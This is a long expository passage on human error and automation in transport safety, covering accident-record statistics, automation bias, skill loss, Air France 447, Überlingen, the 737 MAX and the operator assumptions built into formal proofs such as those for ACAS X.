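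Aviation fits this conclusion less well than the other kinds of transport. Each researcher found nine aviation reports that named individuals and no organization, which is 30% of the aviation reports and more than half of all such reports in the study. Aviation was also the only field in which more reports cited individuals than organizations. One researcher's percentages for aviation causes add up to 108%, so at least one of them must be wrong. But the other's add up to 100% and rank the categories in the same order.

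The classification also involved judgement. In May 2001 a truck with badly maintained brakes failed to stop at the bottom of a ramp in Arkansas and hit a school bus. The NTSB's finding referred to the driver's "inability to stop". One researcher counted this as human error, and the other did not think the board was attributing an error to the driver. Holloway and Johnson say they chose human error when in doubt, so their figures for individuals are more likely to be too high than too low.

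A more serious limit is that Holloway and Johnson read only the NTSB's full reports, not the shorter briefs. They found organizational causes in 63% of the major aviation reports, whereas poor supervision appeared in at most 10% of the airline cases in Shappell's much larger set of American accidents. The categories differ, since Holloway and Johnson also counted failures by regulators, and organizations may really play a larger part in major accidents. But Rasmussen's stop rule would also predict a gap in this direction, because a board that spends a year on an accident and can make recommendations to companies and regulators has the time and a reason to look beyond the crew.

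Investigators may also have changed which causes they name. AeroSafety World's *The Organizational Accident. Or Not* (2017) describes a shift from pilot error, an easy single cause to name, towards latent conditions in organizations. Holloway and Johnson's reports begin in 1996, so they can't show how far earlier investigators looked beyond pilot error.

Holloway and Johnson doubt that any form of transport could become much safer simply by replacing its human operators, because so many of the causes of accidents lie in the organizations around those operators.

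### Accidents that operators prevented

Even the most thorough accident report describes an accident that nobody prevented. When a crew notices a fault and deals with it, the aircraft lands and there is no accident to record. Accident records therefore include the harm operators cause but very little of the harm they prevent.

An invented example illustrates why the size of this gap could matter a great deal. Suppose that in every million flights, 10,000 develop a fault that will cause an accident unless someone acts, and crews handle all but two of them. Crews also cause three accidents by mishandling aircraft that have no fault. The record then contains five accidents, and whoever compiles it could attribute all five to human error.

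Now an airline replaces its crews with a machine that never mishandles a sound aircraft and deals correctly with 99.9% of faults.

| Per million flights | With crews | With the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents in aircraft with no fault | 3 | 0 |
| Accidents after a fault | 2 | 10 |
| All accidents | 5 | 10 |
| Accidents attributed to crew error | 5 | 0 |

If an airline replaced its crews with a machine and accidents doubled, pilot error would disappear from its accident records even though flying had become twice as dangerous. If the machine instead handled 99.99% of faults, there would be only one accident, and the airline would be right to replace its crews. The decision depends on how many faults crews handle and how often they succeed, and a list of accidents includes neither number.

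The nuclear industry has part of this information, because American plants must report serious events even when they cause no harm. Someone who looked only at reactor accidents would miss the crew's recovery at Davis-Besse and every recovery in the events the Idaho team studied.

Researchers who want to count recoveries in other industries have to collect them separately, for instance by watching operators on ordinary days or asking them to report near misses. These reports may also be incomplete, since people may prefer not to mention an error they made and then corrected. Van der Schaaf and Kanse (2002) studied this problem in the chemical industry, in a paper listed in the proceedings *IRIA 2002*.

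### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over what it did. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Similarly, the person who absorbs the blame protects the technology and the reputation of the companies behind it.

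"Moral Crumple Zones" uses Three Mile Island as a case of operators taking the blame for a system they only partly controlled. They were formally in charge of a reactor whose instruments misled them. Some investigators blamed them, but the President's Commission looked beyond the operators. Investigations therefore risk misplacing blame in this way, but don't always do so.

Elish's idea concerns responsibility more than causes, and a person in a moral crumple zone may still have made an error. To judge whether the blame is fair, an investigator has to ask what the person could see and what they could still change in the time available. An operator who types 8 into a clear panel, with an hour to notice before the pressure rises, has real control over the pump. Another operator may watch an automatic controller run the pump for months, until it hands over control ten seconds before the pipe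 bursts. If that operator presses the wrong button, the last action before the burst is also human, and an investigator filling in a form with a single box for the cause could record both accidents as "operator error".

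## Errors that automation creates or makes more likely

Automating a task changes the work left to people, and experiments with pilots suggest that it can also make them worse at that work. For example, an operator who has ten seconds to save the pipe would have a better chance after a morning of running the pump by hand. The popular account of accident records leaves this out. It treats operator error as what is left when machines improve and people stay the same, which implies that automating a task removes the errors people make in it and leaves their other errors unchanged.

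### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process can make the operator's job harder and more important. In her account, a designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible. But the designer can make errors too, and can automate only the tasks they know how to specify. The operator gets the remaining tasks, usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

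Taking over from automation requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced process operator moves a plant to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. A good operator who has spent years watching a screen may control the plant like a beginner. Operators also tend to have to take over when something is already wrong with the process, which calls for more skill than usual.

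Operators have to understand the plant as well. People easily recall only the knowledge they use often, and operators learn how a plant behaves by controlling it and seeing what happens. They also need to know the plant's current state. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. In an emergency, operators don't have time to do this. She also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on former manual operators, and that later generations would lack their skills.

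Bainbridge cited laboratory studies showing that even highly motivated people cannot monitor a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An alarm can be used instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Some managers make operators write down readings to keep them alert, but people can copy numbers without taking them in.

A controller can also hide a fault by correcting for it. If the pump's pipe starts to leak, the controller runs the motor faster and the display still reads 5 bar. The operator sees nothing wrong until the motor reaches its top speed, and by then the leak is large.

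Training helps with foreseen faults, but a simulator cannot reproduce unknown ones. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

Her paper is a short argument that draws on other people's studies, and it does not estimate how often any of this leads to an accident. Researchers have since tested several steps in the argument, mostly in aviation.

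### Losing track of the mode

A mode is a setting that changes how a machine responds to the same command. Suppose the pump's controller has a pressure mode and a flow mode. Typing 5 produces 5 bar in pressure mode, but 5 litres a second in flow mode, at whatever pressure that takes. An operator who has lost track of the mode can type the intended number and still burst the pipe. Nobody could make this error on a pump with only one mode, so the more capable controller introduced it.

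*Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a NASA paper, traces mode confusion to difficulty in identifying the current mode, understanding what the machine is doing in it, and predicting what it will do. It refers to four airline accidents in highly automated aircraft in which mode problems were present.

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, tested how well pilots understood the modes of the flight management system, the computer that flies a programmed route. Twenty airline pilots flew an hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300 trainer, with tasks and questions built into the flight. Fourteen had considerable experience of the aircraft, and six were finishing their training on it.

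Fewer than six pilots had trouble with routine jobs such as changing the route or setting up an approach. Just before take-off, the researchers also asked each pilot how to abandon the take-off at 40 knots. At that speed the autothrottle, which controls engine power, is still pushing the thrust levers forward. If a pilot pulls them back without disconnecting the autothrottle, it pushes them forward again. Above 64 knots the autothrottle no longer moves the levers, so pulling them back is enough.

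Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out the disconnection. Three of them realized their omission when the researchers asked about it directly. One of the four who got it right at once thought it was just standard procedure and did not know what would happen without it. Later in the flight, with the aircraft locked on to the radio beams that guide it to the runway, seven pilots could not name any of the three ways to leave the approach mode, and only three pilots knew them all.

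The take-off result probably overstates how badly pilots would do in a cockpit, because they only described what they would do. Some said afterwards that they could have held the levers back. Sarter and Woods doubted this, since a pilot who does not expect the levers to move has no reason to hold them. The pattern also fits Bainbridge's argument, because pilots knew the functions they used every day but were weak on automation behaviour that matters only in unusual situations.

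### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output, or its lack of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. Checking takes effort, which nearly always seems wasted when the aid is nearly always right. This can lead to two kinds of error. People miss a problem because the aid did not report it, or they follow bad advice even though other information contradicts it.

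Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people's error rates on a simulated flying task with and without a computer aid. According to Aviation Today's *Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), 80 student volunteers took part. Half had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. Aviation Today reports that the other half, who had only their instruments, did better and had much higher response rates.

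People with automation bias can still be safer with an aid than without one. Suppose people working alone catch 90 of 100 problems. An aid reports 99 of them, and its users deal with every problem it reports but never look for others. These users have extreme automation bias, yet they miss one problem while unaided people miss ten. Experimenters studying the bias have to make the aid fail within a short session, so failures affect overall performance far more than they would over years of use.

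Mosier, Skitka and Heers studied professionals, who might rely on a computer less than students would. They gave airline pilots used to automated cockpits opportunities for both kinds of error. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, though this may only mean that careful pilots feel more responsible. Pilots were also likely to "remember" seeing expected signals that had not been there. A crew interviewed after an accident could therefore honestly report a warning that never appeared.

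Adding a second person may not help. In another experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events the automation had failed to report and to follow its wrong directions. Training about the bias reduced the errors of following wrong directions but not those of missing unreported events, perhaps because people can question wrong advice but have no cue to start checking when the automation reports nothing.

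### The skills pilots keep and the skills they lose

In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained people to fly on instruments, then tested them again after four months without flying. Their hand-eye skills, such as scanning the instruments and moving the controls, held up surprisingly well. But their cognitive skills, such as remembering the steps of a procedure and working out where the aircraft was, declined significantly.

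Airline pilots fly often, but automation does much of the flying. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested whether the same difference appears among them. Sixteen pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with various systems on or off. Only two said they at least sometimes practised with all the automatic flying aids off.

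Even so, they could still fly by hand. On arrival at the airport, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in 2% of cases on autopilot and 10% without it, a difference too small to be statistically significant in a group of this size. When they broke off a landing and climbed away, they had more trouble with partial automation than with none. They missed 38% of their assigned speeds with the autothrottle on and a display showing them where to steer, compared with 6% with both off.

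Navigation was much worse. The researchers took away the flight management computer and asked the pilots to navigate by older radio equipment, which all 16 had learned to use but no longer practised with. They could operate the equipment, but many lost track of where they were or what came next. Seven misidentified the point where they should have broken off the approach, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude on their chart. Only one pilot finished without a significant error.

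This experiment alone cannot prove that automation caused the errors, because every pilot in it flew automated aircraft, leaving no comparison group, and nobody had tested these pilots before their skills could fade. But Mengelkoch's study compared people before and after a break, and the two results agree closely.

They also make "loss of flying skill" seem too broad a description. If an airline responded by having pilots steer by hand more often, the pilots would mostly be practicing the skill that survives. They seem to need practice much more in working out where the aircraft is and whether an instrument is wrong.

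### Watching for a failure that rarely comes

If the pump's controller fails once in every 10,000 hours of operation, an operator who watches it for 2,000 hours a year will see a failure about once every five years. Every time the operator checks in between, nothing is wrong, so the operator comes to believe from experience that checking is pointless.

Casner and colleagues measured attention in this situation by asking the pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight or something unrelated to it. The pilots' minds had wandered in 20% of cases with the autopilot on, 12% when they steered by hand with some automatic help, and 7% when they flew with no automatic help. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, and mind-wandering accounted for about 30% of the differences in their performance. This is a correlation among 16 people, and pilots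 with weaker navigation skills may already pay less attention to navigation.

The psychologist Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis to see whether more automation makes failures harder to handle. They ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation, which is higher when a system does more of a given step or takes on later steps. The steps, in order, are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For example, a pump panel that displays the pressure ranks near the bottom, one that detects a leak ranks higher, one that recommends closing a valve ranks higher still, and one that closes the valve itself ranks at the top.

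They combined the results using a correlation called Kendall's tau, which is +1 if performance improves with every increase in automation, −1 if it gets worse every time, and 0 if there is no consistent relationship. The average was +0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 when it broke down and people had to do the task themselves. Some researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees have farther to fall.

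The trade-off was sharpest in six experiments that compared systems that only analysed information with systems that also chose or recommended an action. The averages were +0.68 and −0.90, although the second appears to come from only two of the six experiments. Onnasch and colleagues favour the explanation that people lose track of the situation once they no longer choose the action themselves.

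The numbers are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. Most participants were students, and the ranking treats all statistically significant losses of performance alike, whether slight or disastrous. Jamieson and Skraaning, who looked separately at the results from complex work settings, question whether the ranking method can support any conclusions about the effects of automation.

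### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigation authority (BEA), reconstructs the flight's last minutes from flight recorders that searchers recovered from the sea floor 23 months later.

The aircraft was cruising on autopilot at about 35,000 feet. The captain had gone to rest and left two copilots in the cockpit. Shortly after 2:10 a.m. (UTC), ice crystals probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The flight computers detected that the speed readings no longer made sense, and the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. The flight controls also switched from their normal mode, in which computers prevent a pilot from stalling the aircraft,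 to one without that protection. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift.

The copilot who was flying took the controls and raised the nose to 11 degrees in ten seconds. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed. The other copilot noticed that the speed readings had gone and told him several times to descend. The copilot who was flying lowered the nose a little, but the aircraft kept climbing.

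Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning began to sound continuously. It lasted 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. The copilot who was flying selected full power and pulled the nose up again. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet, stalled and began to fall. By the time the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the disconnection, the aircraft was descending at around 10,000 feet a minute. It hit the sea less than three minutes later.

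The airspeed readings had been wrong for a minute at most. The crew had a procedure for losing them, which relies on setting the aircraft's pitch and thrust, but neither copilot called for it. BEA found several reasons why they may not have understood what was happening:

- No message told them that the computers had rejected the airspeed readings. The screen listed only the consequences, in a quickly changing series of messages.
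- The flight director, a pair of bars on the main display that show a pilot where to steer, vanished and came back by itself in a different mode. Neither pilot called out the change. When the long stall warning began, the bars were asking for a slightly higher nose, and BEA thinks the copilot probably tried to follow them.
- The stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected the data behind it. When the copilot pushed the nose down, which was correct, the data became valid and the warning returned. At least twice he responded by pulling up, and it stopped.

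The flight director's part in this seems to have involved both mode confusion and automation bias, though nobody can know what the copilot was thinking. Skill loss fits less well, because neither copilot had trained in flight to handle the aircraft manually at high altitude or to deal with unreliable airspeed there, so they had little skill to lose. The autopilot had allowed pilots to cruise at that height for years without learning to fly there by hand.

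Another crew might have done better. After the disconnection, the aircraft would have stayed nearly level without any large movement of the controls, but the copilot's strong pull made it climb. In their experiment, Casner and colleagues blocked the simulator's airspeed system and switched off the alerts that would have identified the fault. Fifteen of the 16 pilots followed the false readings until the stall warning went off, but 14 of the 16 then lowered the nose. Eight of the 16 set off the warning at least four times, including one who did so 13 times. The simulator's warning shook the control column, whereas the Airbus used a voice and a sound in a cockpit where another alarm was already blaring. BEA found that other crews in earlier airspeed failures had tended to dismiss brief stall warnings as false.

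BEA's opening summary lists six events that led to the accident. The first is the faulty airspeed readings, and the other five are things the crew did or failed to do. A researcher coding that list would reasonably record human error but miss that most of the crew's errors were responses to the automation suddenly handing them control.

### Fewer accidents, with harder work left to the crew

Automation has probably prevented far more airline accidents than it has caused. The rate of jet hull losses fell steeply after 1990, while cockpits became much more automated. Engines, training and air traffic control also changed over that period, so automation does not explain the whole decline. But experiments also suggest that automation helps. In Onnasch's meta-analysis, people generally performed better with more automation as long as it worked. Bainbridge herself cited a study in which an autopilot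 improved control in a busy cockpit simulator, although people did better by hand on a single simple task.

An invented example shows how accidents can become rarer while crews become worse at dealing with faults. Let *r* be the number of accidents that crews cause in routine flying, *n* the number of faults they have to deal with, and *q* the chance that they mishandle one. Then

accidents = *r* + *nq*.

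Suppose that in a million flights without automation, crews cause nine accidents in routine flying. They also face 1,000 faults, and they handle all 900 easy ones but mishandle one of the 100 hard ones. Engineers then automate routine flying and the handling of easy faults, so crews get less practice.

| Per million flights | Without automation | With automation |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents in routine flying (*r*) | 9 | 1 |
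| Faults left to the crew (*n*) | 1,000 | 100 |
| Chance of mishandling a fault (*q*) | 0.1% | 2% |
| Accidents after a fault (*nq*) | 1 | 2 |
| All accidents | 10 | 3 |

Flying is now more than three times as safe, yet crews mishandle 20 times as large a share of the faults they face. Even if crews had kept all their skill, *q* would have risen tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, because only the hard faults remain. Lost practice then doubled it to 2% and caused one extra accident. An airline that looked only at *q* would greatly overestimate how much skill its pilots had lost. If it looked only at the total number of accidents, it might never notice the one that better practice could prevent.

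The crew also handles 98 of the 100 hard faults, the ones nobody knew how to automate. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a later response to Bainbridge, argues that engineers tend to treat the variability of human performance as a liability, although few of their remedies would work without it. For instance, a procedure for unreliable airspeed is useful only if somebody recognizes unfamiliar symptoms as unreliable airspeed.

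Automation can change how often crews mishandle faults, so an engineer cannot measure that rate under manual control and assume it will hold once the automation is in place. If new equipment cuts the number of faults left to the crew to a tenth, accidents after a fault will still fall unless crews become at least ten times as likely to mishandle each one. How likely they are to mishandle a fault depends on how hard the remaining faults are, how clearly the equipment reports them and how much practice the crew gets.

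## What a component proof assumes about the operator

An engineer can rarely prove anything about the person at the controls, so a proof usually includes an assumption about what that person will do, for example that a pilot starts to climb within five seconds of a warning. If the pilot takes longer, the mathematics is still correct, but it no longer guarantees anything about the flight.

### Assumptions and guarantees

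Engineers who verify a system one part at a time use assume-guarantee reasoning. For each component they write a contract, which consists of an assumption *A* about the component's surroundings and a guarantee *G* about its own behaviour. They then prove that

*A* ⇒ *G*,

meaning that *G* is true whenever *A* is true. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that handles refunds. The assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorization data, and the guarantee is that the agent issues refunds only within the authorized limit.

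For the pump's controller, *A* covers the sensor and the motor, and *G* guarantees that the pressure will stay close to the target. *A* doesn't mention the operator, because *G* applies to whatever target the operator types. A factory manager would prefer a guarantee that the pipe won't burst. To prove that, the engineer must also assume that the operator never enters a higher pressure than the pipe can withstand. If the controller instead refuses targets above a limit, the engineer must assume that somebody set the limit correctly.

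A component can satisfy its contract even when the system fails. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned components, defines satisfying a contract as *A* ⇒ *G*, where *A* is the assumption and *G* is the guarantee. This implication is true whenever *A* is false. Suppose a controller's contract assumes that the operator enters a safe target and guarantees that the pipe will not burst. If the operator enters a safe target in 90 runs out of 100 and the pipe bursts only in the other ten, the controller has satisfied its contract in all 100 runs.

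Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, say that assumptions connect what engineers prove about a model to what is true of the real machine. They collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on software-controlled machines. Assumptions about the mathematical model made up 54% of their classifications, and assumptions about human behaviour less than 6%. The survey left out research on how people interact with such machines, so it doesn't show that engineers in general ignore operators. But Li and colleagues also found that papers often don't state their assumptions about sensors, even when the guarantee depends on them, and papers could easily leave out assumptions about operators in the same way.

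### A limit on the chance of failure

If *A* ⇒ *G* holds, *G* can fail only when *A* fails. Therefore

P(*G* fails) ≤ P(*A* fails).

This requires a sound proof and a model that matches the component as built. If either might be wrong, the right-hand side must also include the chance of that.

An assumption usually has several parts, and the chance that at least one fails is no more than the sum of their separate chances. Suppose that in each run of the pump there is a one-in-a-million chance that the sensor misreads, a one-in-a-million chance that the motor departs from its model, and a one-in-a-thousand chance that the operator enters too high a target. Then

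P(*G* fails) ≤ 0.000001 + 0.000001 + 0.001 = 0.001002.

The operator accounts for 99.8% of this limit, so a better sensor would hardly change it.

The true chance of a burst may be far below the limit. An operator who types 8 and corrects it before the pressure rises has broken the assumption without doing any harm. On the other hand, the limit applies only to harms that *G* rules out. Water at exactly the right pressure can still flood a room if someone has left a valve open. For harm of any kind,

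P(harm) ≤ P(*A* fails) + P(harm occurs although *G* holds).

The contract says nothing about the size of the last term.

### The most that perfect components can achieve

Let *f* be the fraction of a system's total risk that depends on component faults, so that this part would disappear if components never failed and everything else stayed the same. The rest, 1 − *f*, would remain. Perfect components can therefore cut the total risk by a factor of at most

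1 / (1 − *f*).

The popular claim about modern aviation attributes 20% of accidents to machines. If that share, *f*, really were 0.2, perfect components would leave 80 of every 100 accidents and cut the risk by a factor of 1 / 0.8 = 1.25. If *f* were 0.9, they would leave 10 of every 100 and cut the risk by a factor of 10.

The benefit will be smaller if proofs cover only some of the faults, or if operators who trust the new equipment check it less.

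Accidents with several causes make *f* hard to find. Recall the ten invented accidents in which three involved only human error, two only equipment failure and five both. The benefit of perfect equipment depends on what would have happened in those five without the equipment failure:

| In the five mixed accidents | Accidents that perfect equipment prevents | *f* | Largest cut in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
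| Both the failure and the error were necessary | 7 of 10 | 0.7 | 3.3 times |
| The error alone was enough | 2 of 10 | 0.2 | 1.25 times |

A record that lists both causes could look the same in both cases. If both causes were necessary, people who made no errors would also have prevented eight of the ten accidents, so subtracting the human share from 100% is not a valid way to find *f*.

### The pilot in the ACAS X proofs

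ACAS X is a collision avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed as the successor to TCAS. It tracks nearby aircraft and, when one comes too close, advises the pilot to climb, descend or limit the aircraft's vertical speed. The pilot still has to fly the manoeuvre. The aim is to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

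Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, worked out a "safe region" for each type of advice, a set of positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advice will always avoid a near collision. They proved that these regions are safe with a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof.

Following the design of ACAS X, the proof assumes that the pilot begins to comply within five seconds, or three if the system has strengthened its advice. The pilot must then accelerate up or down at no less than a quarter of *g*, the acceleration due to gravity, or a third of *g* for strengthened advice, until the aircraft reaches the advised vertical speed. Before starting to comply, the pilot may do almost anything, including accelerate the wrong way up to a limit. The proof also assumes that the other aircraft keeps flying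 in a straight line.

To see how much the delay matters, suppose that two airliners are flying level at the same height, 20 seconds before they come within 500 feet of each other horizontally. ACAS X advises one pilot to climb at 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second. The pilot flies level for *d* seconds and then climbs exactly as assumed. A quarter of *g* is 8.04 feet per second squared, so by the end of the 20 seconds the aircraft has gained

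*h* = 25(20 − *d*) − 25² / (2 × 8.04) feet.

| Delay | Height gained | Near collision? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 336 feet | No |
| 10 seconds | 211 feet | No |
| 15 seconds | 86 feet | Yes |

In the last row, the advice was sound and the proof is still valid, but the aircraft pass less than 100 feet apart.

The theorem treats the delay as a symbol, so it holds for any value, but checking a real system requires choosing a number. Jeannin and colleagues checked the tables from a development version of ACAS X at 648 billion combinations of position, speed and previous advice. In one check, they assumed that the pilot obeyed the first advice at once and any follow-up after one second. In 11.0 billion of the combinations, none of the available advice met the conditions that they had proved safe. When they changed only these delays, to five and seven seconds, and kept the same tables and traffic,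 the number rose to 14.2 billion.

Not all of those combinations are dangerous, because the conditions are stricter than necessary. The check also assumed perfect sensors and covered only the points listed in the tables, so it did not verify ACAS X as a whole.

Formal methods could still expose bad advice, even though they had to assume that pilots would follow it. In one case, the system told a pilot not to climb. Obeying at once would have led to a near collision that the original path avoided, unless the system changed its advice in time. The developers had found the same problem in simulations and were correcting it.

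Later work has relaxed the assumption about the other aircraft. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, treat the encounter as a game between two pilots. The other pilot may turn, climb or descend within set limits, even in ways that make a collision more likely. They prove that if the encounter starts in a safe region and the other aircraft is not too agile, the pilot who receives the advice always has a manoeuvre that avoids a collision. The guarantee still depends on that pilot following the advice.

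Assumptions also carry over when a later proof reuses an earlier theorem. To demonstrate a way of restructuring a model without proving everything again, *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) reuses the theorem from the simplest ACAS X model, which assumes that the pilot reacts immediately.

### Two crews near Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev Tu-154 airliner collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft had a collision avoidance system (TCAS), but only one crew followed its instructions.

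A controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. TCAS then issued advisories for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend, which would have moved the aircraft apart. According to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), the Boeing's crew switched off the autopilot and pushed the nose down about two seconds after its advisory.

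The Tupolev's crew kept descending. In the BFU's reconstruction of the last minute, one of them says, "It says 'climb'", and another says, "He is guiding us down". Seven seconds after the TCAS advice to climb, the controller repeated the instruction to descend, which the aviation journalist Learmount suggests may have confirmed the crew's decision. They also ignored later TCAS advice to climb faster. The two aircraft collided 36 seconds after the Boeing's first TCAS advice to descend.

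BFU named two immediate causes, the controller's late reaction and the Tupolev crew's descent against TCAS advice. It also named organizational causes. The rules on TCAS from regulators, airlines and the manufacturer were incomplete and partly contradictory. For years, managers of the Swiss air navigation service had let one controller work alone at quiet times of night while the other rested.

The contradictory rules matter because TCAS depends on crews following its advice. In a passage quoted by FlightGlobal, the investigators explain that the system's design allows no other response, and they call clear instructions to crews "an essential prerequisite". The designers could assume that pilots would comply, but regulators and airlines had to make sure they did, and they had not finished doing so.

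The Überlingen collision also illustrates the problem of joint causes. It would probably not have happened if the controller had reacted earlier or if the Tupolev's crew had climbed, so each of these two causes could account for 100% of the risk in this accident.

The Boeing's crew followed TCAS's instruction, and FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* notes that the investigation did not fault them. But they did not fly as the ACAS X proofs assume. A pilot who waits five seconds and then accelerates at a quarter of *g*, as the proofs assume, reaches a descent of 1,500 feet a minute about eight seconds after the advice. The Boeing took about 14 seconds, because its crew started promptly but pushed the nose down gently. They broke no rule, since ACAS X did not exist then. But if a crew that investigators did not fault can be six seconds slower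 than the proofs assume, engineers should measure how often pilots meet the assumption.

The Boeing crew's safety also depended on what the Tupolev's pilots did. A proof that assumes the other aircraft will fly straight would not have covered this encounter, because the Tupolev was descending too.

### The prompt response assumed for the 737 MAX

Boeing's safety assessment of the 737 MAX, an engineering argument rather than a formal proof, also depended on an assumption about pilots. The aircraft's MCAS software could push the nose down by moving the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail. It did so when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the high reading continued, MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds later.

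NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) lists four assumptions that Boeing used for a case in which MCAS acted when it should not:

- Pilots would readily recognize the movement and counter it with the ordinary controls.
- They would need no exceptional skill or strength.
- They would act immediately to relieve the force on the controls.
- They would follow the emergency procedures they had memorized.

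These assumptions were consistent with FAA rules and guidance. Based on them, Boeing classed the hazard as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". A hazard's class determines how strict the equipment's safety requirements are, so an optimistic assumption about pilots led to weaker requirements.

Boeing tested pilots in a simulator by making the stabilizer move, but it didn't simulate the sensor fault that could cause the movement. On the real flights, the false sensor reading also triggered alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagreed, and a stall warning that shook the control column. These warnings made pilots less likely to respond to the stabilizer as quickly as they needed to.

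An invented example shows how much this can matter. The chance of an accident on a flight is

P(accident) = P(sensor fault) × P(crew mishandles it, given the fault).

Suppose the sensor fails on one flight in 100,000. If 1% of crews mishandle the resulting movement in a quiet simulator, the estimated rate is one accident in 10 million flights. If 20% mishandle it with all the alarms going, the true rate is one in 500,000, which is 20 times as high.

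Three crews faced this fault in regular service. The first, on a Lion Air flight in October 2018, dealt with several MCAS movements and then switched off the electric motor that moved the stabilizer. When they switched it back on, the problem returned, so they switched it off again and landed safely. On the same aircraft's next flight, another crew countered more than 20 movements over six minutes before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew switched the motor off, but flight data suggest it was on again shortly before their plane crashed, killing 157.

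The NTSB concluded that none of the three crews, including the one that landed, responded as Boeing had assumed. The other two flights crashed. A proof that MCAS moved the stabilizer whenever its sensor reading was too high would not have helped on any of these flights.

Boeing already had evidence against its assumption. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* says the company decided that pilots could react within four seconds, which helped put the hazard in the "major" class. But in a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds and judged the result "catastrophic". Fortune (2020) reports that an employee asked in an email that November whether the risk rating should go up. CBS News reports that six internal documents mentioned the slow response, but the FAA never learned of it.

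These details come from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Boeing has acknowledged that its assumptions about response times were wrong. One test pilot's slow response does not show how long pilots usually take. But the assessment depended on nearly every pilot responding quickly, so even one slow response from a professional was a serious warning.

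According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. If so, the regulations allowed an aircraft to be certified on an untested assumption about its pilots. A joint FAA and industry study reported in 2002 that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design. In 2019 the NTSB asked the FAA to develop sound methods for checking assumptions about pilots. A working group of aircraft manufacturers was still making recommendations on these assumptions in 2023, and its report, GAMA (2023), lists flight crew assumptions and pilot response time among its twelve main topics.

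### Formal models of operators

Engineers can also describe an operator's behaviour or beliefs mathematically and check them together with the machine. Rushby (2002) does this in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*. He describes both the automation and the operator's idea of it as state machines, which list the conditions something can be in and the events that move it from one to another. A program called a model checker then searches for any sequence of events after which the two descriptions no longer match.

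Suppose that the pump's controller switches from pressure mode to flow mode by itself if the pressure sensor drops out, and that the training manual doesn't mention this. The model checker could find the following sequence:

| Event | What the controller does | What the operator believes |
|---|---|---|
| The pump starts | Runs in pressure mode | It is in pressure mode |
| The sensor drops out for a second | Switches to flow mode | It is still in pressure mode |
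| The operator types 5 | Pumps 5 litres a second, at whatever pressure that takes | It will hold 5 bar |

This lets an engineer find, before an accident, where operators are likely to lose track of the mode. Rushby proposes using such results to decide where to change the design, the training or the procedures. He had earlier developed the method for cockpits with Crow and Palmer in *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions* (1999).

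The result depends on what the engineer thinks operators believe. The engineer can describe those beliefs using interviews, which cover only the people interviewed, or a training manual, which doesn't describe any real person. But if the description based on the manual leads to a problem, anyone who learned from that manual could have the same problem.

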